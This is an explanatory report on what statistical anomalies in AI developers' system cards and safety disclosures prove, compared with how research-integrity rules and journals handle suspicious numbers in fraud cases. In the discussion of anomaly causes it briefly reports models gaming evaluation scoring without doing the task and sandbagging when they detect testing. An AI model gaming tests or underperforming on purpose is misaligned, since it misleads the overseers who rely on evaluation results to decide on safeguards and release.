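# Evidentiary weight of statistical anomalies in AI developers' safety disclosures

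## What a statistical anomaly in a safety disclosure is

Companies that develop large AI models test them before release for dangerous abilities and for the strength of their safeguards, and they publish many of the results. A document that contains such results is a safety disclosure. Most of its numbers are simple, such as the share of harmful requests a model refused or the share of hacking tasks it completed. Readers sometimes find a statistical anomaly, which is a number that cannot be right or that does not fit another number in the same document. What an anomaly proves depends mostly on how many different causes could have produced the same figure.

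### The documents and the decisions that rest on them

The oldest kind of safety disclosure is the model card, a short description of a model's performance and limits. Mitchell and colleagues proposed it in 2019 while at Google, and Hugging Face, a public repository of downloadable models, later adopted the format. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) covers the 500 most-downloaded models there, 498 of which had a card. Safety-specific fields appeared for 376, but these often held only a disclaimer that the model may generate harmful content, with no account of any test and so no statistics that could be anomalous.

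Developers of the most capable models publish a longer document, the system card. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 covers weapons-related knowledge, hacking, the automation of AI research, responses to harmful requests, and the model's conduct as an agent with access to tools. Some of these results inform a yes-or-no decision about whether a model has crossed a risk threshold. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 explains the company's two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model at the lower threshold (CB-1) could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. A model at the higher threshold (CB-2) could do the work of the rare experts needed to make a new kind of weapon. Anthropic judged that Opus 5.5 had passed CB-1 but not CB-2, and released it with the same biological safeguards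 as the Fable models.

Anthropic also publishes risk reports, which present an argument covering several models. Its *Risk Report* (2026) makes claims such as "Expected harm from known misalignment is low", gives the support for each, and includes changes to two danger thresholds since the previous report. A reader who compares results over time therefore has to check whether the thresholds, as well as the scores, have changed.

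In the European Union the equivalent document goes to a regulator. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. A company that signs it must normally give the Commission's AI Office a Model Report by the time it puts a model with systemic risk (in practice, one of the most advanced models) on the market, with no redactions except those that national security law requires. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online edition of the relevant part of the code, lists the contents:

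- the developer's justification for treating the risks as acceptable, including its safety margins;
- all evaluation results that bear on those risks, with an account of how the developer ran and scored each test and how it drew out the model's abilities;
- at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and more if the AI Office asks;
- any available reports from outside evaluators.

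The public gets at most a summary, so an outsider who wants to check a figure usually has only a rounded percentage and a sentence or two about the test. The developer computed the figure from item-level records, which are the transcripts, scores and settings for each question and each run.

These numbers help determine whether a developer may proceed with a model. Under the code, it may do so only if it judges the risks acceptable, using risk tiers it has defined in terms of measurable capabilities. If the risks are too high, it must restrict or withhold the model as necessary, add safeguards, and assess the model again. But a single score may be only loosely connected to the decision. Anthropic bases its judgements about weapons risks on a portfolio of tests and admits some uncertainty about the result. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz complains in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that the company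 does not make clear what higher number would have triggered the next biological threshold. Without a stated cutoff, it is hard to work out how a wrong number would have affected the decision.

### Anomalies and what can cause them

In this report, an anomaly is a reported number that is impossible, very improbable or inconsistent with other reported numbers, *given how the developer describes the test*. A percentage is almost never impossible on its own, but it can be impossible given the stated number of questions, in which case either the percentage or the stated number may be wrong. Whether a result is improbable also depends on the description. Five runs of a test with exactly the same score would be strange if the model's answers vary from run to run, but ordinary if the testers had switched that variation off.

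Inconsistency is the loosest of these grounds. Mowshowitz objects to Anthropic's decision that its model Mythos 5.2 did not cross a threshold for speeding up AI research. A few days earlier METR, an organisation that tests frontier models, had estimated that AI was accelerating such research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and potentially up to 3. He thinks Anthropic therefore could not confidently deny that the threshold had been crossed. But METR's estimate concerned a different, internal model, and 1.9 is just under the sustained doubling that Anthropic mentions in its card for Opus 5.5, so the two statements could both be true. Their apparent conflict is a good reason to ask Anthropic about them, but it is too little to support a conclusion about the company's honesty.

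Once somebody has documented an anomaly and put it to the developer, a regulator or the public, it is a flag.

Many anomalies come from elicitation, which is the prompting, tools, attempts and fine-tuning that testers use to bring out what a model can do. For example, a model that solves a hacking task on one attempt in five will succeed at least once in ten independent attempts about 89% of the time (1 − 0.8¹⁰). A developer could defensibly report 20% as the model's performance for an ordinary user or 89% as its performance for a patient attacker. Under-elicitation is testing with too little effort, so that a model looks less capable than it is. Signatories of the EU code must minimise it, and must at least match the elicitation that realistic misusers could manage.

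Most anomalies have three possible explanations. An *honest error* is a wrong number produced without intent to mislead and without reckless disregard for accuracy. Honest errors include typos and the effects of software faults. The EU code provides for engineering support so that test teams can find bugs or stray refusals that make a model look less capable than it is. An *aggressive elicitation choice* is a test setting that is defensible in itself but that the developer chose because it moves the result in a preferred direction. *Deliberate bias* is knowingly choosing, altering or omitting results so that the disclosure misleads.

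The boundaries between these depend on people's reasons, which do not appear in the document. The same number in a table, measured with ten attempts per task, could come from a sensible setting if the testers had a patient attacker in mind, or from an aggressive one if they tried several settings and kept the one with the convenient answer.

The tested model's behaviour can also produce an odd score. Some models exploit gaps in the scoring to earn points without doing the task. The testing company Gray Swan found rates of this from 0.8% to 62.8% across models, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*. A model may also detect that it is being tested and underperform, which researchers call sandbagging.

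### Which way the developer would like the number to move

People usually suspect a number because they think the developer gains by it. Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025) write in *Audit Cards* that developers have a vested interest in favourable results, and warn that selective reporting can make even a rigorous test misleading. Which results are favourable, however, depends on the test.

A developer has reason to elicit the best performance it can on a capability benchmark, because high scores help sell its models. When Claude Fable 5.2 took first place on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a ranking of general ability, PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* led with the result and described the index as a scorecard that both Anthropic and Google cite.

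Low scores on a test of dangerous capability save a developer money, because a model that crosses a threshold needs stronger safeguards, and those turn away legitimate customers. Anthropic acknowledges in its system card for Fable 5.1 that the model's filters will continue to block some benign uses, and it offers the more permissive version, Mythos 5.1, only to vetted individuals and organisations. A developer that wants to avoid such costs has a reason to put less effort into eliciting dangerous capabilities. The same company can therefore have an interest in trying hard on some tests in a system card and holding back on others, so a reader has to work out which incentive applies to each test.

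Whether a high figure makes a developer look good or bad depends on what it measures and who is reading it. PYMNTS reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber, which the company limited to approved security customers, had found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in Firefox. That figure makes the model more appealing to a security firm. A high refusal rate on harmful requests also makes the developer look good, although a model that refuses too readily will irritate its users.

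An interest in a result is weak evidence that anyone acted on it. Anthropic's card for Opus 5.5 includes the finding that, in agent tests without its production safeguards, the model refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of all the models tested, and a company bent on flattering itself would have left that out. The better-documented trouble is how little readers get to see. Staufer and colleagues scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025 on how fully they set out the context of the tests, from 0 (nothing) to 2 (comprehensive). The average was 0.86 overall, and 0.15 for information on how the evaluators came to be chosen and paid. (The scores measure the reporting, and have no bearing on how well anyone ran the tests.)

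*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examined about 100,000 published results, most of them on ordinary benchmarks. In 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, at least one basic setting needed to reproduce the result was missing, and reporting was least complete where developers reported on their own models. For 98.2% of the pairings of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a score. Where several organisations had reported on the same metric, their figures differed by more than the 5% threshold in about half of the cases. Disagreement between two sources is therefore too common to be alarming in itself. Most figures have no second source, so a check that needs only the printed number and the size of the test is useful.

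### A refusal rate of 94.1%

In *The GRIM test*, Brown and Heathers (2016) describe a way to check whether a reported average is possible. They devised it for psychology, where researchers often report the average of whole-number answers from a small group. These answers add up to a whole number, so only certain averages are possible for a group of a given size. The same is true of percentages, and when they are reported to one decimal place, the test works for samples of up to about 1,000.

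In an invented example, a developer reports in its system card that a model refused 94.1% of 150 harmful requests. Since 94.1% of 150 is 141.15, the nearest whole number of refusals is 141, which is exactly 94.0%. One more refusal would give 94.7%, so no count produces 94.1% under any rounding convention. A test with 150 questions can produce only about 150 of the thousand percentages from 0.0 to 99.9.

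So either the number or the description of the test is wrong. Brown and Heathers write that an impossible average shows, at a minimum, that somebody made a mistake, but gives no information about the true value. *Assumptions, Borderline Cases, and Misapplications of the GRIM Test in Forensic Metascience* (2026), a commentary not yet peer-reviewed, adds that the observations must be whole numbers and the sample size must be known. In a safety disclosure, the condition about sample size is more likely to fail.

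Here are three ways in which the developer could have arrived at 94.1%.

Someone may have mistyped 94.7%. The model refused 142 requests and answered 8, and the correction takes a minute.

The developer may instead have put all 150 requests to the model five times and averaged the results. Five is the smallest number of complete runs that can produce 94.1%, with 706 refusals in 750 responses. In that case the figure is correct, and the only fault is that the developer did not mention the repetition in the card. A sceptic might still ask whether the testers planned five runs from the start or stopped there because they liked the average.

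Another possibility is that 14 requests dropped out of the count, and the model refused 128 of the remaining 136, which again is 94.1%. Fourteen is the smallest number of missing items that makes the printed figure possible. The true rate depends on how the model responded to those 14 requests. If it refused all of them, the rate on the full set is 142 out of 150, or 94.7%. If it complied with all of them, the rate is 128 out of 150, or 85.3%, and the number of harmful requests it answered rises from 8 to 22. If the release standard were 90%, the model would pass in the first case and fail in the second.

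The card shows 94.1% regardless of why the items were dropped. The testers may have set a rule beforehand, such as excluding any request for which the automatic grader returned no verdict. They may have considered several reasonable rules and picked the one that gave the best result, which would be an aggressive choice. Or someone may have gone through the transcripts and deleted the failures.

The 94.1% could also be the plain average of two group rates, for example if the 150 requests were split into two groups and the model refused 74 of 80 in one and 67 of 70 in the other. This arithmetic establishes only that the reader does not know what the number means. A separate calculation is needed to estimate how probable each explanation is, and so how far the anomaly should change anyone's opinion of the developer.

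A corrected figure would not settle how safe the model is either, because a correctly calculated refusal rate can still be a poor guide to how the model behaves in a long conversation. Kumari reported in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* that Anthropic itself argued, in a paper of 13 November 2026, that refusal rates and single-prompt tests may not reveal how models behave in real situations.

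### Reliability and culpability

The example raises two questions that people tend to confuse when they argue about a flag. The *reliability question* is whether anyone can rely on the reported number, whoever is to blame. The *culpability question* is whether someone misreported it intentionally, knowingly or recklessly.

Whether the printed rate is accurate and whether anyone tried to mislead are separate questions. Suppose the testers had a rule, fixed in advance, to exclude responses too long for the automatic grader. Refusals tend to be short, and a model that complies with a harmful request tends to write at length, so the rule would remove failures. The true rate could be near 85.3%, and the testers' only fault would be a lack of foresight. Conversely, an employee might delete 14 items believing they were failures when the model had refused them all. The employee would still have tried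 to mislead, even though the true rate would be 94.7%, slightly better than the printed one.

The question of reliability is also more urgent than the question of blame. Anyone deciding about a release or a safeguard needs to know soon whether the refusal rate is nearer 85% or 95%. Blame can be settled more slowly, which is one reason research-integrity rules provide for investigating it in stages. The two questions require different evidence. Someone with the item-level records can answer most of the reliability question by counting refusals. Those records may show that 14 rows are missing but not why. To find out why, an investigator needs the exclusion rule, the date the testers adopted it, and an account from whoever applied it.

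## How research-integrity rules treat a suspicious number

The Public Health Service, a group of federal health agencies that includes the National Institutes of Health, funds much of the biomedical research at American universities. When someone alleges research misconduct, a university that takes this money must follow the procedure in a federal regulation, 42 CFR Part 93. The Office of Research Integrity (ORI), part of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), oversees the procedure. HHS revised the regulation in 2024. Universities must apply the new version to allegations they receive from 1 January 2026 onwards, according to HHS's notice of the changes, *Public Health Service Policies on Research Misconduct*.

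Under research-integrity rules, misconduct means fabrication, falsification (which includes leaving out data) or plagiarism. Honest error and differences of opinion do not count. A university that finds a wrong number in a paper therefore has not yet found misconduct, and most of the procedure deals with whether someone is to blame for it.

### From allegation to finding

The regulation covers misconduct from the six years before the allegation, with exceptions such as misconduct that could do substantial harm to public health. An allegation can go through three stages. The stages and deadlines below come from *Subpart C—Responsibilities of Institutions* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, and the standard for a finding comes from *Subpart A—General*.

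| Stage | Evidence the university examines | What it needs to go further | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessment | Readily accessible information | An allegation that fits the definition of misconduct, concerns research the regulation covers, and is credible and specific enough to lead to possible evidence | None, but the university must act promptly |
| Inquiry | A first review of the secured records | A reasonable basis for treating the allegation as one of misconduct in covered research, and early signs that it may have substance | 90 days, or longer if circumstances warrant it |
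| Investigation | All relevant records, and interviews | For a finding, proof that someone committed misconduct intentionally, knowingly or recklessly, and that it departed significantly from accepted practice | 180 days, unless ORI grants an extension |

Suppose the refusal rate of 94.1% on 150 requests had appeared in a university paper, and a reader wrote to the university accusing the lead researcher of dropping 14 failures. Its research integrity officer would first assess the letter. It would probably pass, because the reader identifies one figure, explains why it is impossible, and points to records that could show what happened. A letter that only pointed out the arithmetic would be less likely to pass, since an impossible percentage is not in itself an allegation of falsification.

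During the assessment, the officer may talk informally with the complainant but should avoid contact with the researcher in order to protect potential evidence, according to the Office of Research Integrity's *Institutional Assessments* (2025). The university secures the records at the inquiry stage, if possible before or when it notifies the researcher. Keeping the assessment small and quiet also saves money and protects the researcher's reputation if the allegation is dropped.

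The people who run an inquiry decide only whether an investigation is worthwhile. In the example, they might open the log and find 150 rows with 142 refusals, which would suggest that someone had mistyped 94.7%. If they found 136 rows, they would have a reason to investigate. They could not yet conclude that the researcher had falsified anything, because the regulation does not allow findings of misconduct or intent at this stage. HHS had proposed a 60-day limit for inquiries and raised it to 90 days after several commenters asked for more flexibility.

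If the university decides to investigate, it must start within 30 days. The investigators must interview the researcher, the complainant and any other available person they have reasonably identified as having relevant information. They must also pursue signs of further misconduct. The researcher sees the draft report and the evidence behind it, and has 30 days to comment. If the investigators recommend a finding of misconduct, they must name the person responsible in their report, state whether that person acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly, and identify any publications that need correcting. An official other than the research integrity officer then makes the decision, and the university sends the record to ORI.

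### Proving that someone is to blame

The standard of proof is a preponderance of the evidence, so the allegation must be more likely true than not. This is a much lower standard than in a criminal trial, but the university has to prove intent as well as what happened, and an anomaly is mostly evidence of what happened. An exclusion rule that was normal in the field and fixed in advance would clear the researcher over the 14 missing rows. To show that the researcher had deleted failures, the university would need something like an edit history or a colleague's account.

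Recklessness is hard to define. Several commenters asked HHS for examples that distinguish careless supervision from reckless supervision. HHS responded by tying the definition more closely to research and to the risk of fabrication, falsification or plagiarism. Carelessness that falls short of recklessness is not misconduct, even if the resulting number is badly wrong.

The university or HHS has the burden of proof, and the researcher's handling of records can help them meet it. If the researcher destroyed the relevant records after learning of the allegation, and the university shows that this was probably intentional or knowing, the destruction is evidence of misconduct. Refusing to hand over records that the researcher claims to have is also evidence. A researcher who lost the files in a disk failure years earlier fits neither description. HHS did not mean to limit adverse conclusions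 to these two circumstances, so the university could still argue that some other gap in the records was suspicious.

The researcher must prove any affirmative defence, a claim that would defeat the allegation even if the university's facts were right. Credible evidence of honest error also counts when the university's decision-maker decides whether the university has proved its case. According to the Office of Research Integrity's *Honest Error* (2025), a university need not disprove honest error if there is no evidence of it, but it must consider any evidence there is, even if the researcher did not supply it.

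To weigh that evidence, ORI recommends that the university check whether the records support the explanation, whether the researcher's methods match accepted practice, and whether such a mistake is scientifically plausible. The university should also look for similar problems in the researcher's other papers and grant applications. If there are many errors, the committee could examine whether most of them moved the data towards the researcher's hypothesis. A single error in that direction is weak evidence of misconduct, since an innocent mistake can favour the hypothesis by chance. Several are harder to explain, although researchers who recheck disappointing results more carefully than welcome ones will also be left with honest errors that tend to support their hypothesis.

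The Office of Research Integrity suggests considering whether the researcher took reasonable steps to correct the data, and gives the example of someone who readily admits a mistake but doesn't try to explain how it occurred. An explanation is most useful when someone else can check it. "I mistyped 94.7%" can be checked because it implies that the log contains exactly 142 refusals.

### Whether an inquiry can clear someone

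The Office of Research Integrity (ORI) and the universities disagreed about how early a university should be able to accept honest error as an explanation. In October 2023 ORI proposed to bar universities from finding honest error at the inquiry stage. Alex Runko, who directed ORI's investigative oversight, defended the proposal in an interview ORI published. ORI had found that many honest-error decisions made at the end of inquiries were "premature". Runko argued that an inquiry is for preliminary fact-finding, and that a university waits until an investigation to collect the remaining records, conduct full interviews and consider how far the problem extends.

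COGR, an association of more than 200 American research universities and affiliated institutions, objected to the ban in its *Comments on Public Health Service Policies on Research Misconduct* (2023). It argued that universities would have to investigate researchers even when there was already solid evidence of a mistake, which would be unfair to the researchers and could damage their reputations. It said the ban might also discourage researchers from reporting their own errors, and so delay corrections. COGR pointed out that ORI had expressed a similar view about early dismissals in 2005, without putting an explicit ban in the regulation, and had never given a justification for it.

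HHS dropped the ban, agreeing with commenters who thought it would unfairly burden researchers and universities. It also dropped a proposed definition of honest error, "a mistake made in good faith" (quoted in Hogan Lovells' *ORI proposes long-anticipated overhaul of research misconduct regulations*), because most commenters on it considered it unnecessary. A university may now close a case at the inquiry stage if it determines that the researcher made an honest error. It must note any potential evidence of honest error in the inquiry report, and ORI recommends that it explain its reasoning in enough detail for ORI to review.

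An inquiry can therefore clear someone but cannot find them guilty. That seems right when the log confirms a typo. Runko's worry still applies when only the researcher's own account supports the innocent explanation, since a committee that has looked at one paper does not know whether the same mistake occurs in five others. A sensible way for universities to use the freedom HHS left them would be to close an inquiry early only when the records support the innocent explanation.

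### What a journal editor does

A journal editor has fewer powers than a university and usually hears about a problem from a reader. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises editors, has a flowchart for this situation, COPE's *Fabricated data in a published article* (2023). The main steps are:

1. The editor thanks the reader, explains how the journal plans to investigate, and considers getting a second opinion from another reviewer.
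2. The editor explains the concerns to the author but makes no direct accusations.
3. If the author has a satisfactory explanation, the editor apologises, publishes a correction if necessary and tells the reader the outcome.
4. If the explanation is unsatisfactory or the author admits guilt, the editor informs all the authors and asks their institution to investigate. If the author does not reply, the editor looks for current contact details and then approaches the institution.
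5. If the institution finds the authors guilty, the editor retracts the article. If it finds them not guilty, the editor apologises. If it gives no satisfactory answer, the editor can turn to a regulator or research council, and publishes an expression of concern if the doubts remain unresolved.

COPE's general advice on misconduct is that editors should usually leave the investigation to the institution. The exceptions are cases with incontrovertible evidence, such as major plagiarism found with text-matching software or manipulated images found by screening. An impossible percentage is not such evidence, because a typo can produce it.

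COPE's neutral first letter makes it easy for an author to admit a mistake. But it also warns a dishonest author before anyone has copied the data, which ORI tries to prevent by keeping the officer away from the researcher during an assessment. Editors have little choice, because they have no power to seize a laboratory's files.

The flowchart deals with suspected fabrication, so once the institution finds the authors not guilty, the editor's next step is to apologise, even though the number may still be wrong. COPE's separate retraction guidelines cover that case. As Science Editor's *Committee on Publication Ethics Updates Retraction Guidelines* summarises them, a small error that leaves the conclusions intact calls for a correction, while clear evidence that the findings are unreliable is a ground for retraction. Significant and credible concerns with inconclusive evidence of misconduct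 call for an expression of concern. An editor who can establish that a finding is unreliable therefore does not have to wait for proof of fraud.

### Settling reliability before culpability

Grey, Bolland and colleagues (2020), in *Check for publication integrity before misconduct*, recommended that assessing a paper's integrity should normally come before investigating misconduct. They proposed a checklist called REAPPRAISED, which assesses the paper rather than the researcher's behaviour, to help readers, editors and institutions judge which publications to trust. In a later review, *Publication integrity*, three of them (Bolland, Avenell and Grey) report that in their experience the handling of compromised publications is frequently poor.

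One reason to recount before looking into motives is that a doctor or engineer who relies on a wrong figure suffers the same consequences whether it came from a typo or from fraud. A recount is also much quicker than a search for motives. People have less reason to be defensive when asked to recount than when accused of fraud, and COGR has similarly warned that fear of an investigation could discourage self-correction. The regulation leaves room for this order, since its confidentiality rules do not stop a university from acknowledging that published data may be unreliable while a case is still open.

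This could let culprits off. Once a journal has corrected the figure, the pressure to find out what happened may disappear, and a researcher who deleted failures would get the same brief notice as one who made a typing error. If a correction were the worst that could happen, falsifying data would be fairly safe. Early questions about the data would also give guilty researchers time to prepare an explanation or alter the files.

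This objection would be strong against a policy of checking reliability and then stopping, but it is weaker against checking reliability first. A recount that finds 14 missing rows produces evidence that would justify an inquiry, and a correction that explains the cause of the error makes it harder for anyone to pass off a deletion as a typo. Checking first can warn the culprit, but a university can largely avoid this by copying the records before it asks questions. Outsiders and journal editors usually cannot copy the records, so they have to accept losing some evidence about blame in order to learn sooner whether the number is right, which is usually worthwhile when people's safety depends on it.

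### Where an AI developer differs from a university

The same order makes sense for an AI developer's safety disclosure, but much of the machinery around it is missing.

A university has a stake in how it judges its own staff, since it has grants and a reputation to protect. The regulation compensates for this. The university must deal with conflicts of interest among the people who handle the case, and eCFR's *Subpart D—Responsibilities of the U.S. Department of Health and Human Services* says that ORI may respond directly to an allegation before, during or after the university's own response. Still, the university did not write the paper, and its future seldom depends on one result. An AI model's in-house testers work for the company that built the model and hopes to sell it. If an outsider flags a number in the system card, no separate employer can secure the records and question the testers.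 A regulator may be able to demand some of the evidence, depending on its legal powers, but the company will normally investigate itself first.

It is also harder to say who is responsible for a misleading system card. Investigators at a university must name the person who committed the misconduct, but a system card is a company document with many contributors. One team may have chosen the exclusion rule, another run the test, and a third written the sentence that omits the rule. If they all acted in good faith, the card could still mislead, and investigators would find no individual guilty of misconduct.

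A journal editor can attach an expression of concern to an article even if the author objects, but a system card usually sits on the developer's own website, where only the developer can correct or withdraw it. An outsider can publish a criticism elsewhere, but readers of the card may never see it. COPE's procedure also depends on the editor being able to refer a case to the author's institution, and here the editor and the institution would be the same company. The evidence rule about refusing to hand over records is also hard to apply here, because it belongs to a formal proceeding in which the university has a duty to collect the records. A developer owes no such duty to an outsider who questions a figure.

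Finally, the model may already be in use. A university that took the full time allowed would need 300 days (90 for the inquiry, 30 to begin an investigation and 180 to complete it), not counting extensions or review by ORI. Throughout that period, thousands of people could be using an AI model whose safeguards the company chose partly because of the disputed number, and the company might replace the model before anyone reached a conclusion. Medical research can pose the same problem, and a university must notify ORI immediately if it has reason to believe that public health or safety is at risk. A risk of immediate harm is much more common with an AI model on general release, so the developer needs to recount the refusals and, if necessary, tighten the safeguards without waiting for a finding on blame.

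## What was found when flagged studies were investigated

Under research-integrity rules, a suspicious number is a reason to look further. Investigations in medicine and psychology have traced such numbers to causes including mislabelled columns, badly run trials and patients who never existed.

### A screen of 5,087 trials

In a randomised trial, chance decides which participants get which treatment, so the groups should start out alike in traits such as age and weight, apart from small differences of a predictable size. A reader who knows each group's average, size and standard deviation (how widely individuals vary) can calculate how probable the reported differences are. Improbably large differences are suspicious, and so are improbably small ones, because a person inventing data may make the groups match too well.

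In *Data fabrication and other reasons for non-random sampling* (2017), John Carlisle, an anaesthetist at Torbay Hospital in England, analysed 5,087 trials published between 2000 and 2015 in six anaesthetic journals, the Journal of the American Medical Association and the New England Journal of Medicine. For each trial, he combined the participants' starting characteristics into one probability value. If all the trials had been properly randomised and reported, about 10% of these values would have been within 0.05 of 0 or 1. The actual share was 15.2% among the 5,015 trials that had not been retracted and 43% among the 72 that had.

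Carlisle also applied a much stricter threshold of 1 in 10,000. Chance alone would put at most about one trial in 5,000 beyond it, but he found 82 among the unretracted trials. In 43 of them the probability was below 1 in 10¹⁵, so low that he thought the data could not be correct. He did not conclude that anyone had made up the data, and his list of possible causes included fraud, unintentional error, poor methods and correlation between measurements (tall people tend to be heavy, so height and weight are not separate evidence). An accompanying editorial, quoted by Retraction Watch (2017), suggested that a flagged trial was either badly conducted or inaccurately reported. Statisticians have criticised parts of the method.

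The strict threshold flagged only 8 of the 72 retracted trials. Journals retract papers for many reasons, and some, such as a lack of ethical approval, don't show up in a table of ages and weights, so a trial that passes the test may still be unreliable.

### Eleven flags at one journal

The New England Journal of Medicine followed up its own flagged trials and published the results. According to the editors' note, quoted in Relias Media's *Researchers Revisit Landmark Nutrition Trial*, the screen covered 934 of the journal's reports (935 in Carlisle's abstract), and 11 had starting characteristics that did not appear consistent with randomisation. The journal contacted the authors in all 11 cases. Its editor, Jeffrey Drazen, told reporters that it had resolved ten of them within a week, according to the San Francisco public broadcaster KQED. In five, the journal found no error, and Drazen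 said that Carlisle was wrong. In the other five, the authors had confused standard deviations with standard errors.

A standard error measures the uncertainty of an average and equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of people. Suppose two groups of 100 people in a trial have average ages of 60 and 61, with a standard deviation of 10 years in each group. A gap of at least one year would arise by chance about half the time. The standard error of each average is 1 year. If a paper reports that figure as the standard deviation, everyone in the trial appears to be almost the same age, and the chance of such a gap appears to be about 1 in 650 billion. Reporting a standard deviation as a standard error makes groups look too similar.

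A single wrong column heading can produce an extremely small probability. This is the probability of getting the printed figures if both the trial was properly randomised and the authors described the figures correctly, and in these five trials they described them incorrectly.

The eleventh trial was PREDIMED. In *A Mediterranean diet trial's retraction and republication leaves a trail of questions*, Bastian (2018) calls it the most influential trial of Mediterranean diets. It assigned 7,447 people in Spain to a Mediterranean diet with extra olive oil, a Mediterranean diet with extra nuts, or advice to eat less fat. In 2013 its investigators reported that the Mediterranean diets cut the combined risk of heart attack, stroke and cardiovascular death by about 30%.

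After Carlisle's paper, the investigators and the journal spent months rechecking the data. The republished paper, Estruch Riba, Ros Rahola and colleagues (2018), *Primary prevention of cardiovascular disease with a Mediterranean diet*, describes the three faults they found. The trial had enrolled members of the same household without randomising them, one of the 11 sites had assigned some participants to diets without randomisation, and another had apparently used its randomisation tables inconsistently. These departures affected, or may have affected, 1,588 people (21%). They could produce odd starting characteristics, since people who live in the same household or village tend to resemble each other, and assigning them as a block makes the diet groups differ more than they should.

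The journal retracted the 2013 paper in June 2018 and published a new analysis that did not assume everyone had been randomised. The estimated effect barely changed. The rate of heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths was 31% lower with olive oil and 28% lower with nuts than on the control diet, and leaving out the 1,588 people gave similar results. But the evidence was weaker, because without randomisation some other difference between the groups could explain part of the benefit. A spokeswoman for the journal told McCook (2018) that the evidence was still strong, though not as strong as that from a flawlessly randomised trial.

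Drazen said the journal had found no sign of fraud. In *About that quasi-retracted study on the Mediterranean diet* (2018), the statistician Andrew Gelman wrote that the description did not seem to imply fraud but was compatible with fraud, incompetence or something in between. For instance, the researchers might have known about the problem and thought it too minor to mention.

An investigation can find a genuine cause for an anomaly and still miss other errors, and the PREDIMED audit may have done so. Agarwal and Ioannidis (2019), in *PREDIMED trial of Mediterranean diet*, argue that the known faults may not fully explain the odd baseline characteristics. They also found contradictions among the trial's publications. The original paper reported 87 cardiovascular deaths, but a later analysis reported 102 among fewer people over a shorter period. Deaths from cancer, cardiovascular disease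 and other causes in three of the papers add up to 370, but the original total was 348. Agarwal and Ioannidis wanted an independent team to audit the raw data behind all of the trial's papers, of which there were more than 200.

### Two flags that led to findings of fraud

Yoshitaka Fujii, a Japanese anaesthetist, published many trials, often of drugs for nausea after surgery. In 2000, three other anaesthetists wrote to a journal that his data were "incredibly nice" because side effects occurred at nearly identical rates in different groups. He kept publishing for more than a decade afterwards.

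In 2012 Carlisle analysed 168 of Fujii's trials and compared the spread of their figures with what chance would produce. Of the 33 variables he examined, 28 did not match, and the most extreme had a probability below 1 in 10³³ of arising by chance. Carlisle concluded only that the data were too unreliable to contribute to the evidence on which doctors rely.

A committee of the Japanese Society of Anesthesiologists then investigated who was to blame. It looked for raw data, laboratory notebooks and patient records, and interviewed people who had worked with Fujii. It reviewed 212 papers and found fabrication in 172, including 126 trials it judged entirely invented. It could not reach a conclusion on 37 papers and found no evidence of fabrication in only 3. According to *Distribution of combined p-values for baseline variables*, a 2026 paper that applies Carlisle's method to a new set of trials,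 the investigation led to 172 retractions. Fujii's figures were more extreme than most, but the mislabelled standard errors show that extreme figures can have an innocent cause. The missing records and the interviews distinguished his case from the innocent ones.

The case of Francesca Gino, who studied dishonesty at Harvard Business School, depended less on probability. In 2021 the three behavioural scientists who write the blog Data Colada privately reported concerns about four of her papers to Harvard. In one Excel file posted online, participants were sorted by number within each experimental group, except for a few rows. Those out-of-sequence rows supported the hypothesis unusually strongly. Excel keeps a record of the order in which it calculates formulas, and this record suggested that someone had moved the rows from one group to another.

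Harvard could go further because it had access to earlier versions of the data. An outside forensic firm compared them with the posted files and found altered entries that favoured the hypotheses. Gino denied wrongdoing and argued that research assistants had made mistakes or that someone else had tampered with the files. Harvard's committee rejected these explanations and found that she had committed misconduct intentionally, knowingly or recklessly. The university revoked her tenure in 2025.

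Gino sued Harvard and the three bloggers for $25 million in August 2023. In September 2024 a federal judge dismissed all her claims against the bloggers but let part of the case against Harvard continue. The judge treated the bloggers' conclusions as opinions protected by the First Amendment, largely because the posts set out the evidence for them. The ruling offers some reassurance to people who want to publish a flag in the United States, although the bloggers still had to defend themselves for a year.

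### A finding that rested largely on improbability

The case of Jens Förster, a social psychologist formerly at the University of Amsterdam, is harder. In 2012, a colleague complained about three of his papers. The experiments typically compared a group whose treatment was expected to raise a score, a group whose treatment was expected to lower it, and a control group expected to fall in between. In experiment after experiment, the control group's average was almost exactly halfway between the other two.

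The complainant argued that even if the true effects were perfectly linear, the group averages should vary because each group was a small random sample. With 20 people per group, the control average would typically miss the halfway point by about a quarter of a standard deviation. In Förster's papers the misses were far smaller, and the complainant calculated the chance of such straight lines across all the experiments as about 1 in 508 quintillion (a quintillion is 10¹⁸).

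Common forms of corner-cutting do not explain this well. A researcher who drops participants with inconvenient results, or reports only the experiments that worked, tends to exaggerate the differences between groups. Neither habit would obviously tend to put the control group in the middle.

The university's committee considered the pattern very hard to explain, but did not find that Förster had committed misconduct. The complainant then went to LOWI, the Dutch national board for research integrity. In 2014 LOWI concluded that someone must have manipulated the data in one of the papers, published in 2012, and held Förster responsible for a violation of academic integrity. It relied mostly on the statistics. The journal retracted the paper.

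Förster denied manipulating any data and called the verdict a serious misjudgement. He had thrown away the original paper questionnaires, so nobody could compare them with the electronic files. He also argued that the linear pattern might have a cause nobody had yet identified, and that many assistants had helped run the experiments.

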